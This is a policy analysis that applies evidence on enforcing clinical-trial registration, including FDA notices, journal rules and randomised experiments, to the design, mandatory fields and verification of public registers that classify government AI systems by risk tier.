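Changing a trial's outcome measure matters more after researchers have seen the data, because the change can then turn a chance finding into a headline result. An AI system has no comparable cutoff, and its owner may have good reasons to change its purpose at any time. Suppose a city buys software to sort letters about parking and later uses it to sort applications for housing support. The new use may belong in a higher risk tier, and housing applicants need to know about it, even though the change is not wrong in itself.

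The fault therefore lies in an unrecorded change, and either the system or the entry can be the one that changed:

| | Entry stays the same | Entry changes |
|---|---|---|
| **System stays the same** | Nothing to explain | A correction, a new reading of the rules or a convenient relabelling |
| **System changes** | The entry is out of date | A proper update, if readers can see what changed and when |

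A version history shows when a system's risk tier was lowered, so an inspector can ask what else changed around that time. If the system did not change, the agency needs another reason for the lower tier, such as new guidance or an earlier mistake.

The arithmetic of the 20 measures also applies roughly to risk tiers. Under the AI Act, a provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk tier by meeting any one of four conditions. If, for each condition, an honest official has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it applies, and the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong exemption is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A provider that wants the exemption can also switch to another condition when somebody challenges the first. Old versions of the register entry would show the switch, much as old versions of a trial's registration show an abandoned outcome.

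An unchanged entry is harder to check, because outsiders usually have nothing like a trial's published article to compare it with. Officials may reject many of a system's recommendations in the first month, then accept nearly all of them a year later when they face a backlog. An entry stating that they review every recommendation would still be literally true, and its version history would show no edits.

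## What enforcement changed in trial registration

ClinicalTrials.gov kept every old version of its entries, but researchers still rarely disclosed their changes, so a good public record did not by itself produce honest reporting. Journals, regulators, parliaments and campaigners have each added pressure. Most of the evidence on whether this pressure worked compares figures from before and after, so any differences may have other causes. Researchers have tested only a few measures in randomised experiments.

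### The journals' refusal

The only penalty under the journal editors' 2004 rule was losing the chance to publish in the member journals. Zarin's team found that ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 trials on 20 May 2005 and 22,714 on 11 October, a 73% rise. Over that period, sponsors added about 460 trials a week, up from an average of about 50 a week since the registry opened.

Part of this surge was a backlog of ongoing trials, which the editors had given sponsors until 13 September 2005 to register. The longer-term increase was smaller. In a 2007 editorial, the editors' committee reported that the registry held more than 40,000 trials and was adding over 200 a week, about four times the average before the rule.

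The journals' rule probably caused most of the increase, although these counts have no comparison group and the editors were not the only source of pressure. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had concealed unfavourable trials of an antidepressant in children. But the surge came a year after the lawsuit, at the journals' deadline. The little-enforced 1997 registration law had produced no similar surge.

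The rule was strong because researchers wanted to publish in the journals and could not do so without a registry entry. It had little force over those who did not want to publish, which may include a company with a disappointing result. The rule also did not ensure that entries were good, as Mathieu's team found four years later.

US law has a similar requirement for companies seeking approval. According to the FDA, certain applications for drugs, biological products and devices must include a signed form certifying that the applicant has complied with the registry's requirements. Nobody appears to have measured whether the form changes what companies report.

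### From preliminary notice to daily fine

American law also threatens sponsors with fines, and a recent case shows how slowly the process moves. Duchesnay, a Canadian drug company, sponsored a trial of its pregnancy sickness drug Diclegis in pregnant adolescents. In March 2026 the FDA wrote that the results appeared to be missing from the registry. The company had typed results into the submission system as recently as June 2022 but had never completed the process. The letter was the first of three steps:

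1. *Preliminary notice*, or pre-notice. The sponsor has 30 days to post the results or explain why none are due. The FDA then looks at the entry again.
2. *Notice of noncompliance*. The FDA formally finds a violation. AGG's *Open Up Your Eyes*, a law firm's guide, explains that the agency publishes the notice and sends it to the National Institutes of Health for inclusion in the registry. The sponsor has another 30 days to comply.
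3. *Fine*. The law allows up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding. If the sponsor has not complied within 30 days of the notice, it also allows up to $10,000 for each further day. These amounts rise with inflation.

At the amounts written in the statute, a sponsor that posted its results 100 days after the second letter could owe $710,000 (an initial $10,000, plus $10,000 a day for 70 days). The FDA can also seek an injunction or a criminal prosecution.

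Duchesnay reached the second step, a noncompliance letter, in October 2026, seven months after its pre-notice. Addex was the other recipient that month, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

Before those two, the FDA had sent only eight notices of noncompliance. In July 2026, its list, *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, gave no fine amount for any of the eight. The first notice went to Acceleron Pharma in April 2021, after the company failed to answer earlier letters. Acceleron posted its results within a day, according to RAPS's *Another drug firm faces potential fines*.

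The FDA had closed seven of the eight cases by July 2026, 3.5 to 10.5 months after each notice. These periods are a poor measure of how fast sponsors complied, because the FDA did not send Acceleron its closing letter until December 2021. In the slowest case, the FDA (2026) told Mezzion Pharma in January 2026 that the company appeared to have dealt with the problems raised in a March 2025 notice.

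Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group with roots in universities, petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to impose fines. The FDA replied in February 2024 that it has discretion over enforcement, and it declined to commit to fines, according to Citeline's *US FDA To Step Up Listings, But Not Fines, After Petition*. It did agree to publish its pre-notices, which outsiders had previously obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

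### Effective letters, rarely sent

Sponsors that get a pre-notice letter from the FDA usually comply. By December 2023, the agency had sent more than 100 of these letters, and the recipients of more than 90% of them had corrected the problem, according to an FDA article in HealthcareNOW Radio's *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight*. UAEM's *Analyzing delays and enforcement challenges in FDA clinical trial reporting oversight* gives a similar rate for the earlier pre-notices, so the agency and one of its main critics agree on this point.

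The rate may not hold for every overdue trial, because the FDA chose which sponsors to write to. Califf and colleagues explain that the agency selects cases by their risk to public health and may not pursue one when, for example, the responsible company no longer exists.

The number of letters is the weak point. Three counts made at different times show how the pace has changed:

| Period | Pre-notices sent | Average per year |
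|---|---|---|
| 2013 to April 2021 | 58 | about 7 |
| April 2021 to March 2024 | 91 | about 31 |
| March 2024 to April 2026 | 83 | about 40 |

The first count comes from RAPS's *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov*. The newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills gives the total as 149 for March 2024, and the lawyers Wicks and Clissold (2026) give 232 for April 2026 in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*.

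On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results or had not passed the registry's quality check. At 40 pre-notices a year, the agency would need at least 75 years to send one for each of those trials, even if no others became overdue.

A sponsor that is caught can avoid the penalty by reporting within the allowed period, so a large penalty cannot make up for a low probability of detection as it could in the earlier model of incentives. If preparing and posting results costs *C*, a sponsor that reports on time pays *C*. One that waits for a letter pays *pC* on average, where *p* is the probability of receiving one, and this is less than *C* whenever detection is uncertain. Raising the maximum fine would not change this, because a sponsor that complies within the allowed period never faces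 it. Letting sponsors comply without penalty after a letter makes the letters effective, but it also removes most of the reason to report before one arrives.

Perhaps few sponsors reason this way. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". Wicks and Clissold, who advise companies on FDA rules, accept that a few may suppress results but say that the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and unclear responsibility. Duchesnay's half-finished submission could fit either explanation. Missed deadlines are also a good reason to send more letters, since a reminder can help a disorganised sponsor.

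The letters have directly added few results to the registry. Sponsors had posted results for 2,686 covered trials by September 2019 and for 20,039 by April 2025. If 90% of all 232 pre-notices led to results, they would account for about 210 trials, or roughly 1% of the increase. Any larger effect must have come from sponsors who reported because they feared a letter, and no study separates that effect from those of better software, growing university support offices or public criticism.

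In the FDA's analysis, 29.6% of trials highly likely to fall under the law still lacked results, while the independent tracker's figure for April 2025 implies 22%. The two figures probably cover different sets of trials, so the difference between them does not show that reporting got worse.

The law lets the FDA penalise anyone who knowingly submits false or misleading information, but all of the first 58 pre-notices concerned missing information, 57 of them about trial information and one about registration. The FDA can identify a missing result from the registry and the calendar, whereas penalising a false entry requires evidence of the truth and proof that the sponsor knew it. A regulator with the same powers over an AI register would probably penalise blank fields long before it penalised a wrong risk tier.

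### Pressure on universities

In early 2018, Goldacre's team found that European universities and hospitals were far behind companies in posting trial results. The team also launched a public tracker that shows each named sponsor's record. In October 2018 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee criticised British institutions for unreported trials, and early the next year its chair wrote to universities asking what they would do about them. Campaign groups published rankings. British universities then posted many overdue results over the next two years, although no regulator had fined any of them.

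The order of events suggests that scrutiny helped, but the parliamentary letters, the tracker and the rankings arrived together, so nobody can say how much the letters added. A better test would use the same tracker to compare British universities with those in a country whose parliament took no interest.

American universities improved over a similar period. UAEM checked the 40 leading publicly funded ones and found that the share of unreported trials fell from 30% in 2019 to 7% in February 2021, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Has Long Way to Go to Correct Trial Reporting Noncompliance*. The FDA sent its first notice of noncompliance two months later, so such notices cannot explain the fall. Pre-notices were also rare then. But UAEM was campaigning for the change it measured, and the 2017 rule was still new when it made the first count.

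Public pressure seems to work best on what the rankings count. Malički and colleagues observe that many universities monitor the trials that the law covers, while few monitor the rest. In their California sample, 90% of the trials legally required to report results had results in the registry, compared with about 42% of the others. The legal duty may not explain the whole gap, because the trials it covers differ in other ways, such as testing regulated products.

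The gains may also fail to carry over to a new system. Many sponsors failed to report the first results due in the new European registry, despite years of campaigning about the old one. New software and unfamiliar rules probably contributed. In late November, Pkhakadze (2026) reported in *Key Finding* that European regulators were moving to enforce the rules, and that 48% of results had been posted within the legal time limit. It is too early to see any effect from enforcement.

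### Registration as part of approval

Britain has also made it harder for sponsors to forget to register trials. Since January 2022, its Health Research Authority, which runs the country's research ethics committees, has sent the details of newly approved drug trials to a public registry called ISRCTN. Sponsors apply for approval as before, and that application now leads to registration. They can ask to delay publication of some details.

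If every drug trial must have approval and every approval creates a registry entry, only an illegal trial or a technical failure can leave a gap, so no experiment is needed to show that coverage improves. The approvals also give researchers an independent list of trials, which they otherwise have to reconstruct from ethics committees' files. Because each entry comes from the application, people who can refuse permission see the sponsor's description of the trial before the public does.

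Automatic registration does much less once a trial is registered. A registry can create an entry from an application, but it cannot produce results that the sponsor has not analysed or show whether the sponsor will change the main outcome. Amended British regulations, in force since April 2026, add a legal duty to publish a summary of results within a year, and the approval system gives the authority a list of who must do so.

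An AI register could create entries in the same way from contracts or security authorisations, provided that these cover the AI itself.

### Three randomised experiments

Randomised experiments avoid the main weakness of the comparisons above because only chance decides who receives the measure. Three relevant experiments each test a different way of checking what people report.

In the first, Maruani and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2014) tested whether a reminder is enough to get results posted. They identified 379 completed trials that appeared to be required by American law to post results but had posted none. They chose 190 at random, emailed the people responsible a reminder of the requirement, and sent nothing to those responsible for the other 189. After three months, sponsors had posted results for 19% of the trials in the email group and 13% in the other, a difference that could be due to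 chance. After six months the figures were 24% and 14%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

Every ten emails therefore produced about one extra set of results, at almost no cost. But three quarters of the recipients still had not posted results. The senders were academics who could not fine anyone, and an official letter might do better. In the group without emails, 14% posted results, whereas more than 90% of sponsors complied after receiving a pre-notice from the FDA. The trials and the waiting times differ, but such a wide gap suggests that most recipients of a pre-notice would not have complied so soon without it.

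Jones and colleagues (2022) tested whether information alone changes what gets published. In their PRE-REPORT trial, 13 medical journals switched, in a random order, from their usual peer review to giving reviewers a sheet about each trial. It stated whether and when the researchers had registered, when enrolment began, and which primary outcome was in the registry at the start of enrolment. PRE-REPORT covered 419 manuscripts submitted between November 2018 and October 2019.

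The journals published 173 of them. Under ordinary review, 38% (40 of 105) had a clearly defined primary outcome, registered in advance, that matched the published one, compared with 40% (27 of 68) with the sheet. After adjusting for journal and period, the estimated effect of the sheet was a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from a fall of 27 to a rise of 15. The trial found no sign of a benefit, though a modest one is possible.

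Part of the reason may be that a reviewer who learns that a trial was registered late can only ask for a disclosure or recommend rejection. The measure gave no credit for disclosing a switch, so it could have missed that improvement. Still, reviewers who had the sheet did not need to search for discrepancies, and the published outcomes did not improve. This weakens the idea that editors ignore discrepancies only because comparing an article with the registry takes hours.

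The strongest result comes from outside medicine. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to choose and pay their own private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but independent teams that repeated the measurements found that 59% did.

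The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 factories for a different system, which ran for two years:

- The organisers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool.
- Independent teams repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories also cut their emissions, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters, presumably because the regulator could now identify them.

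The four changes were tested together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most, or whether random assignment would work without repeat measurements. A risk tier is also harder to check than the experiment's outcome, a physical quantity that a second team could measure with the same instruments. But the same conflict of interest arises wherever an organisation picks its own reviewer, as in Canada's peer reviews and New York's bias audits.

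### How long the effects lasted

The evidence for each lever covers a different length of time, which affects how much weight it can bear.

| Lever | Type of evidence | Change observed | Period observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals refuse unregistered trials | Before and after | Registered trials up 73% in five months | About two years, with weekly registrations still around four times the old average |
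| FDA pre-notices | Follow-up of chosen recipients | Over 90% complied | Until each case closed |
| Scrutiny of US universities | Campaigners' counts, before and after | Unreported trials down from 30% to 7% | Two years |
| Registration at ethics approval | Follows from the design | Entry for each covered trial | As long as the rule operates |
| Email reminders | Randomised | 24% posted, compared with 14% | Six months |
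| Registry details for peer reviewers | Randomised | None detected | One year |
| Random assignment and central payment of auditors | Randomised | False reports of compliance down 80% | Two years |

The journals' rule and automatic registration persist because they apply to every new trial. Letters, emails and parliamentary inquiries address the results overdue at the time, so someone has to repeat them when the next results fall due. None of these studies shows what happens when the pressure stops.

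The FDA has not imposed any fines, so their effect is untested, but Acceleron's overnight response suggests that a credible threat can be very effective. Penalties for false entries are also untested, and they matter more for risk tiers than penalties for late entries. New York City's weak checks on employers are a warning, because a fine is poorly tested when the authority misses most violations.

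With little extra effort, the FDA could also have used its March 2026 reminders to measure how much an official message adds. If it had sent them to a randomly chosen half of the sponsors first and to the rest six months later, it could have measured this with thousands of trials instead of 379. An authority that opens a new AI register could phase in its first inspections in the same way.

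## Mandatory fields for an AI register used for risk tiering

An inspector can spot a wrong risk tier in an AI register only if the entry contains the facts that determine the tier. Most entries lack these facts, so a wrong tier is harder to spot than an overdue result in a trial registry.

### Five lists of fields

The 24 items in the World Health Organization's Trial Registration Data Set are the minimum that trial registries in its network collect. They include the sponsor, the treatment, the planned number of participants, the main outcomes, the ethics review, and the dates of registration, first enrolment and completion. The sponsor doesn't have to give an opinion about which legal duties apply, but researchers could infer those duties from the facts in the entries.

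AI registers collect fewer facts of this kind and more conclusions:

| | WHO data set (trials) | EU database (high-risk systems) | Dutch register | UK template | US inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it affects | Condition, treatment, outcomes | Intended purpose | Purpose and impact | Role in the decision process | Purpose and outputs |
| Number of people | Sample size | None | None | Frequency and scale of use | None |
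| Human review | Not applicable | In the attached instructions | Description | Description | Extra questions for high-impact uses |
| Supplier | Sponsor and funders | Provider's name and address | Supplier | Supplier, company number, type of procurement | Bought or built in-house |
| Dates | Registration, first enrolment, completion | Status only | Start and end | Phase only | Start of operation |
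| Legal basis or approval | Ethics review | Certificate, if there is one | Legal basis | None | Security authorisation |
| Organisation's own tier | None | Implied by registering | Category A to D | None | Answer on "high-impact" |

The British list is the most useful for judging how much a system influences decisions. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), a guide for public bodies, has separate fields for how staff use the output, how they review it and how people can appeal. Das and Guha did not count an appeals field in the British register, perhaps because they used a shorter version of the records. The 2025 template for the American list replaced several questions about deployment dates with a single one, according to FEDmanager's *OMB Issuing Updated Guidance on AI Use Cases*.

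None of the four AI registers requires entries to state the share of outputs that staff override. The British guide illustrates its fields with a fictional council that uses an algorithm to allocate about 3,000 school places a year. Officers can override the algorithm, and the council counts how often they do, but the sample entry doesn't give the number.

The list of mandatory fields is weakest for systems that providers have exempted from the high-risk tier. Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the AI Act shows nine items, two of which the European Union deleted in 2026. The other seven are the provider, anyone submitting on its behalf, its representative, the system's name, its intended purpose, the condition that exempts it and its status. EU lawmakers wanted a lighter duty for systems that pose no significant risk. But that assumes the provider has classified the system correctly, and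 other people need the entry to check whether it has.

One of the deleted items was a short summary of the grounds for the exemption, which a provider could have filled with stock phrases. A yes-or-no question on whether the system profiles people would be more useful. Because profiling rules out the exemption, a "yes" would immediately show that the exemption was wrongly claimed. A false "no" would be a misstatement of fact, which is easier to prove than a bad legal judgement.

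The Act also requires public authorities to register their use of high-risk systems, but not of exempted ones. If a provider wrongly exempts a system, the authority using it does not have to file the entry that would be most likely to expose the mistake.

### Facts before the conclusion

A better register would collect facts from which anyone can derive a tier, and record the organisation's own classification in a separate field. The facts would include the decision and number of people affected, whether staff can overrule the output and how often they do, the supplier, the contract number, the dates and the legal basis.

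Recording the facts behind a tier lets a reader who disagrees with it see whether the dispute is about the facts or the rule. It is also easier to hold organisations to a fact than to one reading of a phrase such as "principal basis".

The third advantage is that analysts can measure the effect of a rule change. Nobody can say how many of the American uses that lost their top-tier label in 2025 did so because of the new definition. If the 2024 entries had contained the relevant facts, an analyst could have applied the old and new definitions to the same systems and counted those whose tier changed.

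The American inventory already follows part of this principle because its answer for exempted uses separates the presumption from the agency's conclusion, but the field omits the facts behind both.

The register's software could apply the published rule to the reported facts and display the result beside the tier the organisation chose. If the two differed, the organisation would have to explain why. The calculated tier would show inspectors which entries to check, but it would not be a legal ruling, because a few fields cannot capture every circumstance.

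### A fraud score with two entries

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to score 40,000 claimants a year for fraud risk, and the software flags 2,000 of them. The agency pauses each flagged claimant's payments and opens an investigation unless a caseworker cancels the flag first. Caseworkers cancel 2% of flags, or 40 a year, so 1,960 people have their payments paused.

The agency believes that the system is not high-risk because people make the decisions. It could describe the system in either of two ways:

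| Field | Bare entry | Factual entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Assists staff in detecting fraud | Scores each claimant's risk of fraud with a model trained on past cases |
| Decision affected | Blank | Whether to pause payments and investigate |
| People a year | Blank | 40,000 scored, 2,000 flagged |
| Can staff overrule it? | Staff make the final decision | Yes, before payment stops |
| How often do they? | Blank | 40 of 2,000 flags |
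| Does it profile people? | Blank | Yes |
| Legal basis | Blank | The section of the benefits law that allows payments to be paused |
| Supplier and contract | Blank | Company number and contract number |
| Dates | In use | Contract signed, launch, last major update |
| Organisation's tier | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |

The agency's own conclusion is the same in both, but a reader would classify the system differently:

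| Rule | From the bare entry | From the factual entry |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Possibly exempt, as a preparatory task | High-risk, because it profiles people |
| US federal rules | Possibly not high-impact, if the caseworker's judgement counts as the real basis | High-impact, because staff accept 98% of flags |
| California | Probably high-risk | High-risk |

The AI Act result depends on pausing a benefit falling under the Act's listed use of access to public benefits, and on the software counting as AI under the Act. The override rate barely affects this result, because profiling rules out an exemption even if caseworkers cancel most flags. The exemption conditions also depend on what the provider intends the system to do, and a provider may never learn how caseworkers behave. Under the American test, the override rate is the most informative fact in the entry. In California it makes little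 difference, because assisting a significant decision is enough for the rules to apply.

The override rate in the example is also ambiguous. "Staff overrule it in 2% of cases" could mean 800 of all 40,000 scores. If all 800 were cancelled flags, caseworkers would be rejecting 40% of the 2,000 flags, which looks like serious review. Instead of a percentage, a register should therefore ask how many outputs went against the person and how many of those staff changed.

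A 98% acceptance rate shows that caseworkers agree with the score, but they might have reached the same decisions without it. An inspector could test this by having them judge a sample of cases without seeing the score. No law fixes the rate at which a tool becomes a principal basis for decisions, so a low override rate should require the agency to explain its tier but not determine the tier automatically. An agency could also manipulate its override rate by telling staff to cancel a quota of weak flags, though this would spare some claimants a paused payment.

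A new system has no override figures, so its first tier has to be based on the decision affected, the people involved and whether the system profiles them. The agency should review the tier once it has a year of override counts.

### One product, several uses

Many offices now buy a general chatbot and use it for dozens of tasks, so a register has to define what a single entry describes. The law firm CMS gives an example from recruitment in its *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). A recruiter who uses Microsoft's Copilot to translate or summarise CVs, but assesses each candidate personally, has few duties under the AI Act. If the recruiting team uses Copilot Studio to build an agent that scores and ranks candidates, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system. A single entry for "Copilot" could not give the correct tier for both uses.

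Under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), the duty to register also depends on how a tool is used. Software that turns handwriting into text is out of scope if a department uses it for an archive, but can be in scope if it is used for application forms, because reading some people's handwriting poorly could affect whether their applications succeed. However, the policy also says that only one record is published per tool. A department that follows this literally could register the archive software once and later use it for applications without creating a second record.

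The best unit is a use that affects people. Suppose a city gives its staff a chatbot and they use it for five tasks:

| Use | Entry |
|---|---|
| Drafting internal emails | Covered by the product record |
| Translating leaflets | Covered by the product record |
| Summarising meetings | Covered by the product record |
| Summarising residents' appeals for the officials who decide them | Its own entry |
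| Ranking applications for housing support | Its own entry |

The product record would hold the supplier, the contract and the version, and each entry would link to it. The city could then find every affected use when the supplier changes the model. In the EU database, a public authority's entry must similarly link to the provider's, but only for high-risk systems.

An organisation should create a new entry when the decision, the group of people affected or the legal basis changes. Without this rule, it could split one use into several entries to make it look smaller. For example, the benefits agency could register its fraud score separately in 20 districts and report an average of 2,000 claimants in each instead of 40,000. The decision and legal basis are the same in every district, so the rule should say explicitly that dividing the same group by place or office does not create a new use.

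The rule can also group several models together. The British school example uses one model to estimate travel times and another to allocate places, and both belong in one entry because parents receive one decision. Peljto and colleagues cite Murad, who argues that disclosure should cover the whole decision-making system instead of the algorithm in a narrow technical sense.

Each entry needs a permanent identifier. OMB forbids agencies to reuse the identifier of a retired use, which prevents a new system's record from being confused with an old one's. OMB also tells agencies to report a use when they are unsure whether to include it. This is sensible for chatbots, because staff often find new uses before anyone has classified them.

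### Blanks and withheld information

Readers need to know whether an empty field means that the answer does not exist yet, that the question does not apply, that nobody knows, or that the organisation wants to keep the answer private. According to Peljto and colleagues, Soizic Pénicaud and the group IA Ciudadana surveyed 34 European registers and recommended that public bodies justify missing information instead of leaving fields empty. A register can enforce this by rejecting empty fields and offering four alternatives: "not due until" a date, "not applicable", "not known" and "withheld", the last three with a reason.

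The British exemptions policy has the most developed rules for withholding information. A department publishes whatever it would have to release if somebody requested a full internal record of the tool under the Freedom of Information Act. It removes or generalises the rest, and withholds the whole record only in the rare cases where it could not even confirm that the tool exists. The policy warns against using commercial confidentiality too broadly and encourages departments to tell suppliers before they bid what they will have to disclose.

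The policy's weakness is that a full record may never exist. The earlier guide "highly recommended" completing a record even when a department could publish none of it, but did not require it. A department may therefore withhold a field it never filled in, which leaves a supervisor with nothing to read. The policy also recommends a vaguer description over a blank but does not require officials to label fields they have made vague, so a reader cannot tell whether an answer is vague out of caution or carelessness.

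The policy suggests writing "EXEMPT" in a withheld field, followed by a reason. One of its two examples gives only "National security". The other explains that details of the datasets could help hostile actors evade the tool and endanger Britain's defences, and cites the applicable section of the Freedom of Information Act. Only the second example gives readers enough detail to challenge the exemption.

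Because some information must stay secret, each system needs a full entry that a supervisor can read and a shorter one for the public. The German proposal that Peljto and colleagues used as a checklist divides its 30 fields into public and internal ones.

The non-public section of the EU database has shorter entries than the public one, even though only the Commission and certain national authorities can open it. In the non-public section, providers of high-risk systems omit the description of the data and the operating logic. Authorities that use these systems omit the summaries of their assessments of effects on fundamental rights and data protection.

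The gap is widest for exempted systems. A provider that decides its police software is not high-risk must register it in the non-public section, but does not have to state there which exemption condition it relied on. A supervisor will see the provider's details and the system's name, purpose and status. The list of required items still refers to the member states where the system is available, although the 2026 amendment deleted that item from the annex. Supervisors can demand the provider's assessment, but the entry gives them little help in choosing which ones to demand. Adding the exemption condition and the answer on profiling would reveal nothing to the public.

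The Act requires systems used in critical infrastructure to be registered at national level rather than in the EU database. Whether supervisors get enough information about them will depend on what each country collects.

The public should at least learn how much is missing. A register could publish the number of withheld entries for each organisation and tier, unless even the number would cause harm. Readers could then distinguish a police force with two public entries and 12 withheld ones from a force with only two entries in total. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) is a partial precedent, since it required agencies to submit metrics on AI uses that they did not have to list individually.

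### The burden of more fields

One objection to requiring more fields is that they will create more work and more blanks. The American inventory, which has 36 columns and many gaps, seems to support this. A small agency with no lawyer might fill a long form with vague phrases or not register at all. Not registering would be worse for readers than a short entry.

But length only partly explains those gaps. The Dutch register also asks about risks and legal basis, yet its completion rate in Das and Guha's data is about 84%. Many of the American systems are still in development, so some answers do not exist yet.

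The UK government estimates that writing an entry takes three to five hours once a team has the information. At five hours each, all 1,507 Dutch entries would take about 7,500 hours, or less than five years of one person's work. Gathering the information can take far longer, but even at ten times the effort, the total for the Dutch register, the largest national one in Europe, would be under 50 person-years. Organisations should gather much of this information anyway. For example, an organisation should know the legal basis of its own fraud score.

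A register can reduce the burden if its first question is whether the output affects a decision about a particular person or organisation. Most systems in the Canadian register are for employees, and many of them could be registered with a short entry. The remaining questions should depend on this answer, not on the tier the organisation chooses, so that choosing a low tier no longer shortens the form. An organisation can still answer falsely, but it would have to deny a plain fact to do so.

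Organisations could then fill in the rest in stages, as the facts become available:

| When | Facts due | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or start of development | Identifier, organisation, supplier, contract number, decision affected, legal basis | Codes, fixed lists, a link to the law |
| Before launch | Launch date, expected number of people, profiling, whether staff can overrule the output, appeal route, impact assessment | Dates, numbers, yes or no, links |
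| Before launch, in separate fields | The organisation's tier, the rule it applied and its reasons | Fixed list and a short text |
| After each year in use | People affected, outputs against them, outputs that staff changed, successful appeals | Numbers |
| On a change of use or retirement | Date, what changed, effect on the tier | Date, fixed list and a short text |

This list has more items than most registers, but only two need more than a sentence or two. That would make the form harder to fill with stock phrases and easier for software to check for gaps. Das and Guha propose a similar form with a common core and optional modules on subjects such as procurement, human involvement and appeals. For risk tiering, the modules on human involvement and appeals should be compulsory whenever a system affects people.

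Other useful fields, such as training data, need not be mandatory. Training data matters a great deal for judging whether a system is accurate or biased, and Peljto and colleagues regret that the Dutch standard has no separate field for it. But it rarely decides the tier, and specialists who need it could follow a link to the technical documentation.

The yearly override counts are the most demanding field, because somebody has to record every time a caseworker overrules the software. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, which could supply part of the data. This requirement doesn't apply to systems that a provider has exempted from the high-risk category, although their override counts would be the most revealing. A public body can close that gap by asking for software that counts overrides when it makes the purchase. Adding the function later may mean paying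 the supplier again.

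## Verification and sanctions for an AI register used for risk tiering

Factual fields make a wrong risk tier easier to spot, but the organisation still supplies the facts. Some checks on those facts are quick enough to run on every entry, while others take days and suit only a sample.

| Check | What it covers | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software rules | Every entry | Blanks, stock phrases, contradictions between fields | False answers that agree with each other |
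| Staff review before publication | Every entry | Vague or implausible answers | Well-written false answers |
| Matching with other records | Every entry, plus systems that have none | Unlisted systems, wrong suppliers and dates | Systems missing from both records |
| Audit of sampled entries | A few hundred entries | False facts and wrong tiers | Unlisted systems |
| Inspection of the system | A few dozen systems at most | How officials really use the output | Changes after the visit |

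### Checks before publication

A reviewer from the National Library of Medicine reads each ClinicalTrials.gov entry before it goes online. Under the registry's *Protocol Registration Quality Control Review Criteria* (2018), the reviewer marks each problem as major, which the sponsor must correct or address, or advisory, which is only a suggestion.

Many of the criteria compare one field with another. For instance, a trial that has begun enrolling people should have ethics approval, and a single-group trial should have only one arm. A sponsor would not usually answer that a trial involves no FDA-regulated drug if the entry lists a drug and an American site. This last comparison comes closest to checking a risk tier, because the sponsor's answer helps determine which legal duties apply.

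Other criteria concern the content of the answers. The sponsor has to name each outcome's measurement and when researchers will take it, so "safety" and "quality of life" are not acceptable outcomes. "TBD" and "N/A" are not acceptable in free-text fields. The registry commonly returns incomplete or inconsistent entries, according to *Common Errors*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco.

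The criteria also state that review "cannot ensure that the information is 'truthful and non-misleading'", and an entry can appear online and still break the law. The registry's *Results and Document Upload Quality Control Review Criteria* give the same warning about trial results. Someone who reads only the entry can see that two answers conflict but cannot tell which is false, and has no reason to question two false answers that agree.

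Software could run similar comparisons on an AI register as soon as an organisation submits an entry:

- If the system profiles people and the provider claims an Article 6(3) exemption, the software should reject the entry, because the law does not allow the combination.
- If staff changed none of 2,000 outputs and the tier relies on human review, a reviewer should ask for an explanation.
- If the system is in use but the entry has no launch date, the software should send it back.
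- If the entry cites a legal power to refuse a benefit but describes the system as internal administration, a reviewer should ask what the system contributes to the refusal.

A reviewer could catch many problems in self-reported entries, as the Dutch register shows. In October 2026 Digital Government announced the results of two studies by the government's internal audit service, one of which examined 37 entries from ten central government organisations. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that administrative fields were nearly always filled in well, but most substantive fields departed from the register's publication standard. The field for trade-offs listed almost nothing but advantages. In two thirds of the entries, the impact assessment field listed no assessment, and an outsider could not follow a third of the entries.

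Thirty-seven entries are too few to estimate precise rates, but a reviewer could have returned most of them without a site visit. If a register reviews entries before publication, each one should also carry a warning like ClinicalTrials.gov's, stating that nobody has verified its tier, or readers may mistake publication for approval.

### Matching entries with other records

An authority can check the register against records that organisations keep for other reasons. Software contracts show which products an office has bought, and payment records show whether it still pays for them. This works best for purchased systems, which registers seem particularly likely to miss. Five of the ten Dutch organisations in the audit had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and two of them called this a blind spot. It was also sometimes unclear whether the developer or the user should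 file the entry.

Suppliers could help the authority find unregistered systems. If a company sells the same fraud detection product to 30 municipalities and only six have registered it, the authority has 24 to contact. One request to the supplier replaces hundreds of searches through municipal contracts.

Data protection records can also be used to check a register. Dutch public bodies that process personal data for automated risk selection must say so in their privacy statements, and central government has agreed to do this by 31 December 2026, according to Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), a letter to parliament. Central government also plans to register its risk selection algorithms by then. From January 2027, anyone could therefore compare an agency's privacy statement with its register entries and ask about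 any differences.

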